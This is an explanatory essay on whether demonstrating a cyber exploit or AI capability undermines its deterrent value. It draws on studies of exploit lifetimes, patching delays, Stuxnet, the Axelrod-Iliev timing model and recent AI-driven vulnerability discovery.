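# Does revealing an AI capability spoil it, as revealing a cyber weapon does?

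## What are exploits, patches and deterrent signals?

A use-and-lose capability is one whose value falls sharply once its owner uses or reveals it. The standard example in the study of cyber conflict is the exploit, a means of getting into a computer through a flaw in its software, because anyone who learns of the flaw can start repairing it. ("Use it or lose it" describes weapons that lose their value if their owner waits.) This limits the use of exploits for deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from acting, usually by letting it know what would follow if it did. A state with an excellent exploit may be unable to show it to the government it wants to deter, because that government could then repair the flaw. AI systems can now do many things that governments might want their rivals to know about, including hacking, and it is not obvious whether revealing those abilities would spoil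 them in the same way.

### One flaw, from discovery to the last unpatched machine

Suppose a firm named Halden sells a program that water engineers use to run pumping stations from their desks, and 10,000 stations use it. (The firm and all the figures are invented.) The program skips its password check after one unusual sequence of commands. That is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* more broadly, to include weak procedures and internal controls.

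In January of the first year, an analyst in a country's intelligence service notices the flaw and writes a short program to take advantage of it. Her program is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Halden doesn't know about the flaw, so it has had zero days to fix it. Security specialists therefore call the flaw a zero-day, and they use the same word for an exploit that depends on it. The service keeps quiet, and for two years the program gives it access to every station that runs Halden's software.

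In March of the third year, a student who has never heard of the analyst finds the same flaw and reports it to Halden. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability the maker already knows about. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Halden needs five weeks to write and test one, and during those weeks the exploit works at the pumping stations as well as before.

Once the patch comes out, it protects only the stations that install it. Six thousand do so within a month and another three thousand by the end of the year. The rest take longer, and not always through carelessness. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter from a 2009 study of American cyberattack policy, points out that a security fix sometimes stops another application from working, so an administrator has to weigh the protection against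 losing something the organisation needs. One of Halden's customers finds that its billing program crashes after the update, and waits eighteen months for a new program. Another has forgotten who looks after the machine. The last unpatched station stays in use until the seventh year, when its owner scraps it.

Over this period, the exploit works on fewer machines each month, but more people can use it, because once a flaw is public, anyone with moderate skill can attack the systems that still have it. This is mostly a loss for the intelligence service. The exploit it alone used to get into 10,000 stations now works on a few hundred, which may not include the ones it cares about, and criminals can use it too.

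Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, divides exploits along the same timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*: zero-days, N-days without a patch, and N-days with one. He ranks zero-days as the most powerful because the defender has no warning, but adds that experienced cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known exploits. One reason they can is that an exploit may still work after a patch is issued, as happened in 2017. Thieves had apparently stolen a set of exploits for Microsoft software from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploits online, according to a VICE article from that year that drew on reporting in *The Washington Post*. The NotPetya attack still used those exploits when it hit computers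 around the world at the end of June 2017.

### Access and payload

An exploit cannot do much alone. The National Academies' chapter lists three requirements for a successful cyberattack (a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload) and compares the target to a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a path to the cabinet, which is a very different problem if the cabinet is aboard the International Space Station rather than in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does after opening the cabinet, such as shredding the papers or quietly altering a few of them. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* instead uses a model that Herr published in 2014, in which a cyber weapon consists of a propagation method, an exploit and a payload. The propagation method is how the weapon travels, for instance on a removable drive or through a compromised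 website.

In the Halden case, access is easy at a station that engineers reach over the internet. At a station with no outside connection, an attacker would need an accomplice in the building or a way to tamper with the equipment before delivery. Access can also come and go, as in the National Academies' example of a submarine whose office network connects to the internet in port and to nothing under water. The payload might switch off the pumps or only copy the maintenance records. Sabotage and spying differ technically only in the payload, so an engineer who discovers an intruder may not be able to tell which is under way.

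Much of the work goes into these other parts. Lin and Zegart, in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, a volume on offensive cyber operations, note that an attacker often has to prepare a target well in advance, for example by installing a hidden "back door" to deliver the payload later. They also stress that an attack demands a lot of precise, current intelligence about the target. A patch removes the flaw but does not by itself remove a back door that an intruder has already installed. The defender also need not wait for a patch, since unplugging the machine from the internet may cut off the access, and changing its settings may make the exploit fail. From here on, "countermeasure" means anything the target does that stops a revealed capability from working, including a patch.

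### Deterrence, ability and resolve

To deter someone is to discourage them from doing something they might want to do, as opposed to compelling them to do something they might not. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, describes the two classic methods of deterrence. Deterrence by denial means preparing so that an attack would fail, typically by stationing enough force where it would come. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, perhaps somewhere else, even if the attack succeeds. Most real policies mix the two. In computing, a water company that patches promptly is practising denial, and a state that threatens to stop a neighbour's pumps if the neighbour invades is practising punishment.

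Analysts use "cyber deterrence" to mean either deterring a cyberattack with any sort of threat or deterring any sort of attack with a cyber threat. Booth and Reddie (2026) distinguish the two in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* They ran a wargame 394 times with 1,090 players, in which each player chose a move, heard the other players' threats and could then reconsider. Players planning a cyberattack backed down about as readily as players planning a conventional one, but cyber threats changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did. The use-and-lose argument concerns cyber threats, where the exploit is the punishment. Such threats may be weak for a reason unrelated to secrecy. Booth and Reddie doubt that disbelief in the threatener's capability explains the gap, and they note that cyber operations generally destroy less.

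Mazarr and colleagues argue that the value of any deterrent step "depends entirely" on how the potential aggressor perceives it. According to Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, the target of a threat judges both the threatener's ability to do damage and its resolve, meaning its willingness to carry out the threat. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 units of value by seizing an island, and believes there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will retaliate. It will be deterred only if it expects retaliation to do more than 40 units of damage. If it thinks the rival can do only 20, it will go ahead, even if the rival could really do 100. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, state the general rule that "secret capabilities cannot deter."

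Announcing the 100 does not prove the ability, because a government that could do only 20 would announce the same. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) starts its account of deterrence from the fact that states cannot see one another's intentions. The same is largely true of weapons that no outsider has inspected. A rival can instead rely on a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would not find worth imitating. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes several kinds in a 2023 brief on AI. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. It sinks costs when it commits resources upfront that it cannot recover. Both mainly show resolve. To prove ability, a state can more simply perform a feat that would be impossible without the weapon.

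### A missile test and an exploit

A missile test is such a feat. Other governments can watch the missile fly and estimate its range, and a state without a working missile cannot fake the flight. The test proves that the state has a working missile, but not that it is willing to use one. It uses up one missile and leaves the rest of the stock about as useful as before.

A test does give something away. Gartzke and Lindsay grant that most elements of military power suffer from disclosure, because an opponent who knows how a weapon performs and where it is can prepare for it. They except nuclear weapons, because defence against them is so nearly hopeless that preparation helps little. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything else, but it drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let American satellites photograph its bases. Disclosure weakens a conventional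 weapon, such as a new kind of radar jammer, more than a nuclear missile but less than a cyber weapon.

Lin and Zegart give the physical reason for the difference. A torpedo with a large enough warhead will damage any ship it hits, wooden or steel, but a small change in a computer's configuration can often defeat a cyber weapon altogether.

In the second year of the pumping station example, only the intelligence service knows of the flaw. Its government wants to warn a neighbouring country whose waterworks run on Halden's program. An official visits that country's ministry with a laptop, opens a valve at a station the minister chooses, and closes it again. That afternoon the ministry's engineers take the stations off the internet, and within a week they have worked out from their records which commands moved the valve and have telephoned Halden. The demonstration proved that the official's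 government could stop the pumps, but it also prompted defences that have probably removed that ability. If he had only said that his government could do serious harm to the water supply, the ministry would have had nothing to repair and little reason to believe him.

The official's demonstration spoils the exploit because the party he needs to convince also controls the flawed machines. If he had shown it to an ally that did not use Halden's program and could keep a secret, the exploit would still work.

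Strategists use the term "brandishing" for deliberately showing a capability to deter or coerce. Libicki's RAND report, *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (2013), starts from the observation that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. Healey (2023) considers the problem less severe, arguing that a capability does not become useless as soon as its owner reveals it, because attackers go on exploiting known flaws for years.

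### The argument, and what it would mean for AI

According to the use-and-lose argument, a state can deter a rival with a weapon only if the rival believes the weapon works. With an exploit, evidence that convinces the rival is usually also enough for it to find and patch the flaw. Exploits kept secret don't deter anyone, so a state must choose between preserving its best exploits and revealing them to deter rivals.

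All of this depends on the flaw being in the rival's own machine, where the rival can reach it, whereas an AI capability is not in the rival's machine. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to its input. Its computing power comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, on which its owner trains and runs it.

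A rival that sees a model demonstrate a capability cannot patch the model, but it can prepare its own systems against that capability, train a model that has it too, or try to steal the weights. These responses would hurt the first owner in different ways. Copying, for example, leaves the original model working and removes only the advantage of being the only one with the capability. If a model finds zero-days, a demonstration might make the flaws it reveals useless, but the model could still search for more. Whether an AI capability is use-and-lose depends on how much of its value a rival could destroy in these ways, and how quickly.

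## Why would revealing a cyber weapon spoil the threat to use it?

Cyberattacks quickly become less effective with use, as Libicki argued in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), because each one gives its victim a reason to look for the flaw it exploited. In the Cold War, by contrast, the thousandth nuclear bomb could do as much damage as the first.

According to *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, how quickly an exploit stops working depends on whether the victim can tell that something has happened and can easily prevent it from happening again. Spying can continue for years because it often goes unnoticed, whereas an attack that shuts a system down is obvious at once. A demonstration meant to deter is like a shutdown in this respect, since it achieves nothing unless the target notices it.

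The owner may lose more than the exploit it used, because it has to find another flaw, and the next exploit may do less damage, work in fewer circumstances or require an accomplice on site. In a chapter for the National Academies, Libicki adds that each good exploit may take longer to find than the one before.

Still, the target may not fix the flaw. Administrators may mistake the attack for an ordinary fault, or fix one symptom of a deeper problem. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the target has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, then write and install a patch. If any of these steps fails, the exploit may still work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* therefore goes too far in claiming that showing a cyber weapon "effectively sacrifices it forever." The use-and-lose argument needs only the weaker premise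 that a revealed exploit will probably have stopped working by the time its owner wants to use it.

### From proof to repair

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state has no way to prove its ability without helping the target find the flaw. Any threat detailed enough to convince the target is also detailed enough to help it patch or reconfigure its networks. They also argue that ambiguity itself does not deter, contrary to the common view, though vagueness can let a weak state pass for a strong one. They think the United States' promise to answer cyberattacks at a time and place of its choosing gets its credibility from the country's other weapons.

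This reasoning is weakest in assuming that whatever convinces a target also lets it make repairs. Seeing an effect, such as a valve opening while the minister watches, is enough to convince a government, but its engineers need to know the cause to repair the software. The ministry in the pumping station example had good records; one with poor records might have been just as frightened and taken a year to recover. But some countermeasures don't require knowing the cause. The ministry took the stations off the internet, for example, though it then had to send engineers out to each one.

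Both governments might be better off if the sender could show its exploit and the target could credibly promise not to defend against it. They could then agree on how much damage the exploit could do and bargain on that basis. But once the target has seen the exploit, it has every reason to break its promise, so the sender keeps the exploit hidden. Gartzke and Lindsay call this a commitment problem, and their historical example is Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack there, because the Americans could not credibly promise to leave their fleet where it was. The problem is extreme in cyber operations, where one disclosure can undo months or years of preparation.

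Keeping the secret can be dangerous too. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a state that has broken into the computers an adversary uses to command its nuclear forces. In a crisis, neither side sees a need to back down, because the intruder believes it has disabled the adversary's missiles and the adversary believes they work. If the adversary discovers the intrusion but can't remove it immediately, the intruder can use it to extract concessions for a while. The adversary can repudiate those concessions once it has cleaned its systems, but until then it may feel pressure to strike before it loses anything more.

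### The flaw, the access and the existence of a capability

The side making the threat loses most if it reveals the software flaw its weapon exploits. The software's maker can then release a patch to every customer, so the weapon also begins to fail against countries that had no part in the dispute. Gartzke and Lindsay note that zero-days sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market but are worth almost nothing once they are public.

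If a state names the system it can reach without revealing the flaw it would use, the flaw may still work elsewhere, but the threat to the named system can be spoiled just as badly. Libicki's example in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* is a threat to attack China's Three Gorges Dam in retaliation for any interference with the Hoover Dam. The more precisely a state names its target, the more likely the other side is to protect or disconnect it. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for an exception when an attacker has hidden radio-controlled devices in hardware that the target can't easily reach, because the target would then know about the access but be unable to close it in time.

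A state can also show that it is good at cyber operations without revealing a particular flaw for the target to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay think such a reputation may discourage serious challenges in general, even if it does little in a specific crisis. The United States probably gained some of this reputation when its cyber operations were exposed and when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, though its officials regarded both as damaging. Libicki (2018) says in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that the possibility of a cyber reprisal is inevitably part of the US deterrent as long as other countries know what the United States can do.

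An opponent can't learn very much from a reputation, however. According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war* (2013), which summarises Libicki's RAND report on brandishing, a successful display declares a capability, suggests that its owner might use it in a particular circumstance, and indicates that this would really hurt. General skill supports the declaration, but it doesn't establish that a particular country's waterworks would fail, or for how long. The side making the threat may not know either. In his 2009 book, Libicki points out that the same attack on a replica of the target can give widely different results, because a computer's internal state is always changing, and that rehearsing inside the real system risks alerting the system's owner.

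Some threats do damage just by being disclosed. Libicki observes that a state can make a rival distrust its own data by suggesting that it has already corrupted that data. The rival then has to check its records even if the claim is false.

Some cyber weapons also lose their effect faster than others. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* (2018) offers six propositions about why some are more "transitory", meaning that they can cause harm only for a shorter time. He attributes this to the type of vulnerability, the access and the payload, and to characteristics of the attacker and defender. For example, a patch can remove an error in a program, but it can't stop employees from giving their passwords to a plausible stranger. Smeets concludes that short lives favour great powers, presumably because they can best afford replacements. He also suggests that they may explain why states have used cyber weapons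 much less than espionage tools.

### Stuxnet, and sabotage that needs an unsuspecting target

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to another, and the United States and Israel are widely reported to have built it. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant by making some of them speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong. Operators normally expect up to a tenth of their centrifuges to fail. At Natanz more than a fifth may have failed, and the Iranians blamed their parts and their engineers, some of whom they fired. The worm then escaped to computers outside Iran, and security specialists in Belarus found it in 2010. Gartzke and Lindsay report that it had taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks.

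The discovery exposed the flaws and also showed that someone was able and willing to sabotage a nuclear programme in this way. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, argue that revealing this ability and willingness does separate harm to the saboteur. In their model, a sender threatens sanctions to make a target abandon a project, and may also secretly sabotage the project so that it looks less promising than it is. The target sees only how well the project seems to be going and doesn't know whether the sender can sabotage it, so it has to guess how much of the trouble is real.

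Suppose the project is worth 100 to the target and sanctions would cost it 30, so it gives up if it thinks its chance of success is below 30 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.) The true chance is 50 percent, but sabotage makes it look like 25 percent. A target that has never heard of such sabotage believes the lower figure and gives up. A target that sees an even chance that the sender can do this averages the two figures to 37.5 percent and carries on. A target that is certain of the sabotage corrects its estimate to 50 percent and also carries on.

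At that point the sender gains nothing from sabotage but can't safely stop. If it stopped, and the project really had only a 25 percent chance, the target would still assume sabotage, take the 25 percent for 50, and continue with a project it should have dropped. So a capable sender can end up worse off than if it had never had the capability and could prove it. A sender that lets others believe it has a capability it lacks is also worse off, because the target blames sabotage for its own genuine failures. In this kind of operation, the target's knowledge that a capability exists harms the sender, even when every exploit is still secret.

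Vićić and colleagues find some support in what happened next. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel. After a blackout there in 2021, its foreign minister told lawmakers that the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks. They also cite North Korea, whose leader reportedly ordered a search for American sabotage after a run of failed missile tests and went on honouring his engineers. That case is weak, since experts disagree about whether the United States seriously attempted such sabotage. The Iranian case has a problem too, because Iran signed its nuclear agreement in 2015, about five years after the discovery of Stuxnet, when it should already have been discounting its failures. Vićić and colleagues answer that the negotiations had their own momentum by then, but concede that nobody can know whether the talks would have begun without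 the worm. The mathematics is sound given the assumptions, but neither case shows how large the effect is.

### Use it now or keep it

Because using an exploit may destroy it, its owner has to decide when using it is worthwhile. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision with three numbers. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next year. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused will still work next year. P is below 1 because someone else may find the flaw, or the target may replace the software. The third number, w, is the value today of one unit of gain next year, typically about 0.9.

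The stakes change from year to year. They may be high in a war and low in a quiet peace, and the owner knows this year's stakes but not next year's. Its best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the exploit only when the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance that they do in any given year, G the average gain in such years, and V the value of owning the exploit. If the owner uses it, it gains G now and keeps an exploit with probability S, which is worth wSV today. If it waits, it gains nothing now and has wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

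V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = uG / [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a fair die. If w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, using the exploit every year is worth 5.47. Waiting for a six lowers the value to 2.94, because the exploit will often stop working before a six comes up. The best policy is to use it whenever the stakes are three or more, which is worth 5.77.

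Using the exploit when the stakes are s gains s and leaves the exploit worth wSV, while keeping it leaves it worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the value lost by using it. In the example, that loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 2 are slightly too low to justify using it.

Low stealth and high persistence both mean the owner loses more by using the exploit now, which is a reason to wait. Stakes that are usually small and occasionally enormous have the same effect, and Axelrod and Iliev think such stakes are typical of international affairs. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the example should wait for at least 8, and so use the exploit in half the years instead of two-thirds of them. Criminals who steal credit card numbers face much the same stakes every day, so they have no reason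 to wait.

Stuxnet fits the model. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. It was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, at least for the United States and Israel. All of this favours early use. But Axelrod and Iliev chose the case knowing how it had turned out and didn't put numbers on it, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it. Their account of Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco is more relevant to deterrence. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations, the company noticed promptly, and the clean-up took four days. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran hurried because it wanted audiences at home and abroad to see that it was not passive. If so, Iran accepted low stealth because it wanted the attack to be noticed.

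The model also helps with an old disagreement over whether the short life of cyber weapons restrains states. Libicki thought it would, since such a weapon, like surprise, is best saved for when its owner needs it most. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich feared instead that a state would attack early, before its advantage disappeared. Libicki has low stealth (S) in mind, which means that an exploit is unlikely to survive being used. Krepinevich has low persistence (P) in mind, which means that it is unlikely to last even if unused, so the owner must "use it or lose it". An exploit can have both. In the example with the ordinary die, if S is 0.1 and P is 0.9, the owner should wait for stakes of four or more. If P is 0.2 instead, the owner should use the exploit in the first year, whatever the stakes. Predicting restraint therefore requires knowing how long an exploit would last unused,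 as well as whether it would survive use. Libicki saw some of this himself. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* recommends using the best attacks sparingly, but also acknowledges that their owners face "a bit of a use-it-or-lose-it dilemma".

### When showing an exploit strengthens the threat

Axelrod and Iliev's model is about using an exploit to gain something directly. The official with the laptop instead had to decide whether to show one as a deterrent. A short calculation, with purely illustrative numbers, covers that decision.

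Let q be the probability the target assigns to the sender having a working weapon, and let D be the damage that weapon would do. Before any demonstration, the target expects qD of damage if the sender tries to use the weapon. A convincing demonstration removes the doubt about whether the weapon existed, but it also shows the target what to look for. If r is the chance that the weapon still works afterwards, the expected damage becomes rD. Showing the weapon therefore strengthens the threat only if r is greater than q.

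Suppose q = 0.2 and D = 100. The secret weapon then poses a threat of 20. If the target can repair its systems quickly, so that r is 0.1, a demonstration cuts the threat to 10. If repairs are slow and r is 0.6, it raises the threat to 60. The government in the earlier example would give up on seizing the island only if it expected retaliation to do more than 40 units of damage. A demonstration would therefore deter it if repairs are slow, but encourage it if they are quick.

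The damage D appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the weapon's destructiveness doesn't affect whether to show it. The target's prior belief does matter. A state with a strong reputation, say q = 0.8, weakens its threat by showing an exploit unless r is above 0.8. A state that nobody takes seriously has much more to gain from showing one. The use-and-lose argument amounts to the claim that r is usually lower than q. Whether that is true depends on how long exploits survive disclosure and on whether the sender has only one, since a state with many might sacrifice one to make the others believable.

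Strictly, deterrence depends on the target's own estimate of r. Libicki warns that after a painful attack, a country may believe it has fixed the problem and carry on as before. If it is wrong, the exploit still works but no longer deters. The public can also make the opposite error and go on feeling exposed after engineers have fixed the problem.

The calculation leaves out resolve. A sender might persuade the target that it is serious by giving up a valuable exploit. If the target then raised its estimate of the chance of retaliation from one in four to one in two, that would exactly offset a fall in the threatened harm from 20 to 10. But the target might equally conclude that a government that opens a valve and closes it again is reluctant to do more.

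It also leaves out the loss of surprise. Suppose the sender thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of war, in which a working exploit would be worth 100 units to it, and the exploit has a 0.9 chance of working if it stays secret. If showing the exploit lowers that chance to r and doesn't change the chance of war, the sender loses 0.1 × (0.9 − r) × 100 units of expected value. That is 3 units if r is 0.6 and 8 units if r is 0.1, and in the second case the sender has also weakened its threat.

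## How long do exploits keep working?

An exploit like the one against Halden's pumping program stops working after someone discovers the flaw, writes a patch and installs it. Each step has its own timescale, and arguments about cyber deterrence often use a figure for one step to answer a question about another. For example, the long life of secret exploits isn't evidence that an exploit will keep working after it is shown, because a demonstration ends the secrecy. The time it takes to write and install a patch largely determines r, the chance that a revealed exploit still works. Showing the exploit strengthens the threat only if r is higher than the target's earlier degree of belief in the weapon.

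### How long a flaw stays secret

The best-known figures come from RAND. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from the years 2002 to 2016, over half of which used flaws that were still publicly unknown when the data ended. They estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its finder discovers the flaw. The spread is wide. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. (Ablon and Bogart also write that "any given exploit" is likely to live between 5.39 and 8.84 years, but those must be the error bounds on the average, since half of all exploits fall outside the much wider range from 1.5 to 9.5.)

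These figures give an estimate of persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work a year later, which Axelrod and Iliev had to assume in their model. If a quarter of exploits fail within 1.51 years, about 17 percent fail each year. Of the rest, two-thirds fail over the next eight years, or about 13 percent a year. Persistence is therefore around 0.83 at first and 0.87 later, close to the 0.8 in Axelrod and Iliev's example with the die. The true values may be a little higher, because Ablon and Bogart count an exploit as dead once the public knows of the flaw, even though many machines may still have it.

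Outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of zero-days in a year. The figure depends heavily on the period measured. Ablon and Bogart found an overlap of less than 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole fourteen years. Exploits can also stop working for other reasons. The researchers who found a flaw may publish it themselves, or a programmer may post the bug to a mailing list without realising that it affects security. A maker may rewrite the faulty code for an unrelated reason, after which the exploit works only on old versions. Some flaws are never patched, however many people know about them, because the maker no longer maintains the product.

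Ablon and Bogart found no feature, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that predicted an exploit would last a long time, but so few exploits in their data had stopped working that they could easily have missed one. Exploits bought from third parties stopped working sooner, after 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers also knew about them.

All the data came from one private research group, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. In slides from a 2017 conference panel, Herr, Ablon and colleagues describe the group as a "proxy for a nation-state". That may be right, but outsiders can't check how closely its stock of exploits resembled a government's.

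A second study found higher rates. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, its Android operating system, Mozilla's Firefox browser or OpenSSL, an encryption library. Of 2,679 flaws, 12.7 percent had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records were poor. For example, only one finder was listed for Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm discovered it within days of each other.

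In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. These rates and RAND's 5.7 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that secret flaws are discovered two or three times as fast as RAND thought. Herr and colleagues measured how often people who wanted to report flaws found the same ones, mostly in the short period before a patch removed the reason to report. Such people use similar tools and chase the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a private group was hiding, and they suspect that the overlap was small because the two looked for different flaws in different ways. An intelligence agency probably loses its secret flaws at a rate closer to RAND's, unless its staff search the way everyone else does.

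Herr and colleagues mention one small test on a real government stock. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the exploits that the Shadow Brokers leaked from the NSA. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but five flaws are too few to rely on, and nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock they made up.

### Patches that take weeks and installations that take years

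After a demonstration, the target knows that a flaw exists. In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, challenged the academic consensus with evidence that people are slow to write and install patches.

His main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to log their activity. It affected over 15 billion devices and may be the most serious vulnerability ever discovered, yet developers needed two weeks to produce fixes. Nearly a year later, roughly a quarter of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions. One US federal agency reported spending 33,000 hours on repairs. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected the flaw to remain in some systems for a decade or longer.

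EternalBlue, one of the exploits the Shadow Brokers leaked, also kept working for years. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 relied on it, which gave people a strong reason to install the patch. Yet two years later more than a million machines were still vulnerable, and criminals were using it in the most frequently detected ransomware of 2019. Healey also cites a study in which Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at RAND analyzed 5.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws. Two-thirds of the attempts targeted flaws at least five years old, and more than a third targeted flaws at least ten years old.

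This is good evidence that r is above zero, but most of it doesn't show how far above. Attempts can be common even when few succeed, because trying an old exploit takes a criminal almost no effort and can be worthwhile even if it works on only one machine in a thousand. The million machines still open to EternalBlue were presumably a small fraction of those open in early 2017. The Log4j downloads come closest to measuring r for a whole economy. They suggest a value of about 0.25 after a year, although they include downloads for unimportant machines as well as important ones.

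Healey uses work by the firm Kenna Security to describe how the advantage shifts between attackers and defenders. Attackers have the advantage until a patch appears. A week or two later, defenders gain it, and for six or seven months they patch machines faster than attackers try to exploit them. Then attackers regain it, because most owners who still haven't patched have stopped trying. Healey thinks brandishing should work best whenever attackers are ahead. That seems right for the first few weeks, when nearly every machine is still vulnerable. Half a year later, attackers are ahead only among the most neglected machines, and a government might not change its policy to protect those.

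### A ministry and a multitude

Healey accepts that the use-and-lose argument is largely correct when the threat is against a narrow target, such as a single government department or company. A capable organisation that has just watched an intruder at work knows roughly where to look and has a limited number of machines to clean. Even so, in 2014 the US State Department had to fight Russian intelligence teams inside its network to get them out, in what Healey likens to hand-to-hand combat that can last days or weeks. Most organisations are much slower, taking 75 days on average to contain a breach after they detect it. An exploit that keeps working for two weeks could outlast the crisis for which its owner revealed it.

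The most damaging attacks, however, have usually hit thousands of organisations at once. Healey's example is Sunburst, a Russian spying campaign discovered in late 2020, which reached other organisations through the company SolarWinds. Three months after the discovery, the US government could say only that it had "largely" removed the intruders from federal systems. Healey imagines that Russia still had this access, undiscovered, in early 2022, and rebooted every infected machine just after a speech in which Vladimir Putin told the United States to stay out of Ukraine. The Americans could not have removed the intruders in time to make the threat empty. But the reboot would also have shown them which machines to clean, and Russia would have given up a superb source of intelligence.

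Healey disagrees with Gartzke and Lindsay largely because they have different targets in mind. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about threats to systems such as the computers that command nuclear weapons. A country has few of these and guards them closely, so a revealed exploit should soon stop working on them. Healey is thinking of the thousands of firms and offices that share a piece of popular software, where a revealed exploit can work for years. A threat to the guarded systems frightens a government more, but a threat to ordinary ones lasts longer, though over time it shrinks to the places whose owners take the least care of their systems.

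### Will AI burn the hidden stocks?

All of these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching, which has changed very quickly. In June 2026 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before that spring, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). The AI company Anthropic had announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws without human help, and had started Project Glasswing, in which about fifty partner organisations use the model to check their own software.

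If AI systems search the same software that intelligence agencies have already searched, they should find some of the agencies' secret flaws. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day exploit in software that AI models examine so heavily that the exploit's owner must expect it to stop working soon. She argues that many of the best offensive security researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that they naturally train the models on the most popular products, which are also where the most valuable exploits are.

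Buyers of zero-days used to assume that only the seller also knew about the flaw, but the buyer of a half-day has to allow for the chance that rivals and the manufacturer may find it soon after. The tool that found it may also belong to a company the buyer doesn't trust. d'Antoine thinks a half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, so its owner needs to use it promptly and have a way of producing more.

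Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests how much would have to change before this advice was right for a state. In their example with the die, an exploit has a 0.4 chance of surviving use. At BUSBY's early persistence of 0.83, the owner should still wait for stakes of at least three. The owner should use the exploit immediately, whatever the stakes, only if persistence falls below about 0.6. AI would therefore have to raise yearly losses from about 17 percent to about 40 percent. That could happen to exploits for web browsers, but d'Antoine offers no data on how long half-days last. She also runs Margin Research, an offensive security firm, and her conclusion that buyers should move faster and work more closely with industry would suit such firms. She does, however, call some predictions about AI replacing human researchers far too extreme, and she concedes that a count of reported flaws is an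 imperfect guide to the number of usable exploits.

A bolder version of the claim is that AI wipes out states' secret stocks of exploits altogether. For an exploit to stop working this way, a model has to examine the right software and find the same flaw, someone has to check the finding and report it, the maker has to write a patch, and the target has to install it. The early steps sometimes succeed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, noticed that another bug-finder, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. But that overlap was in open-source software, which anyone can read and several AI projects were searching at once.

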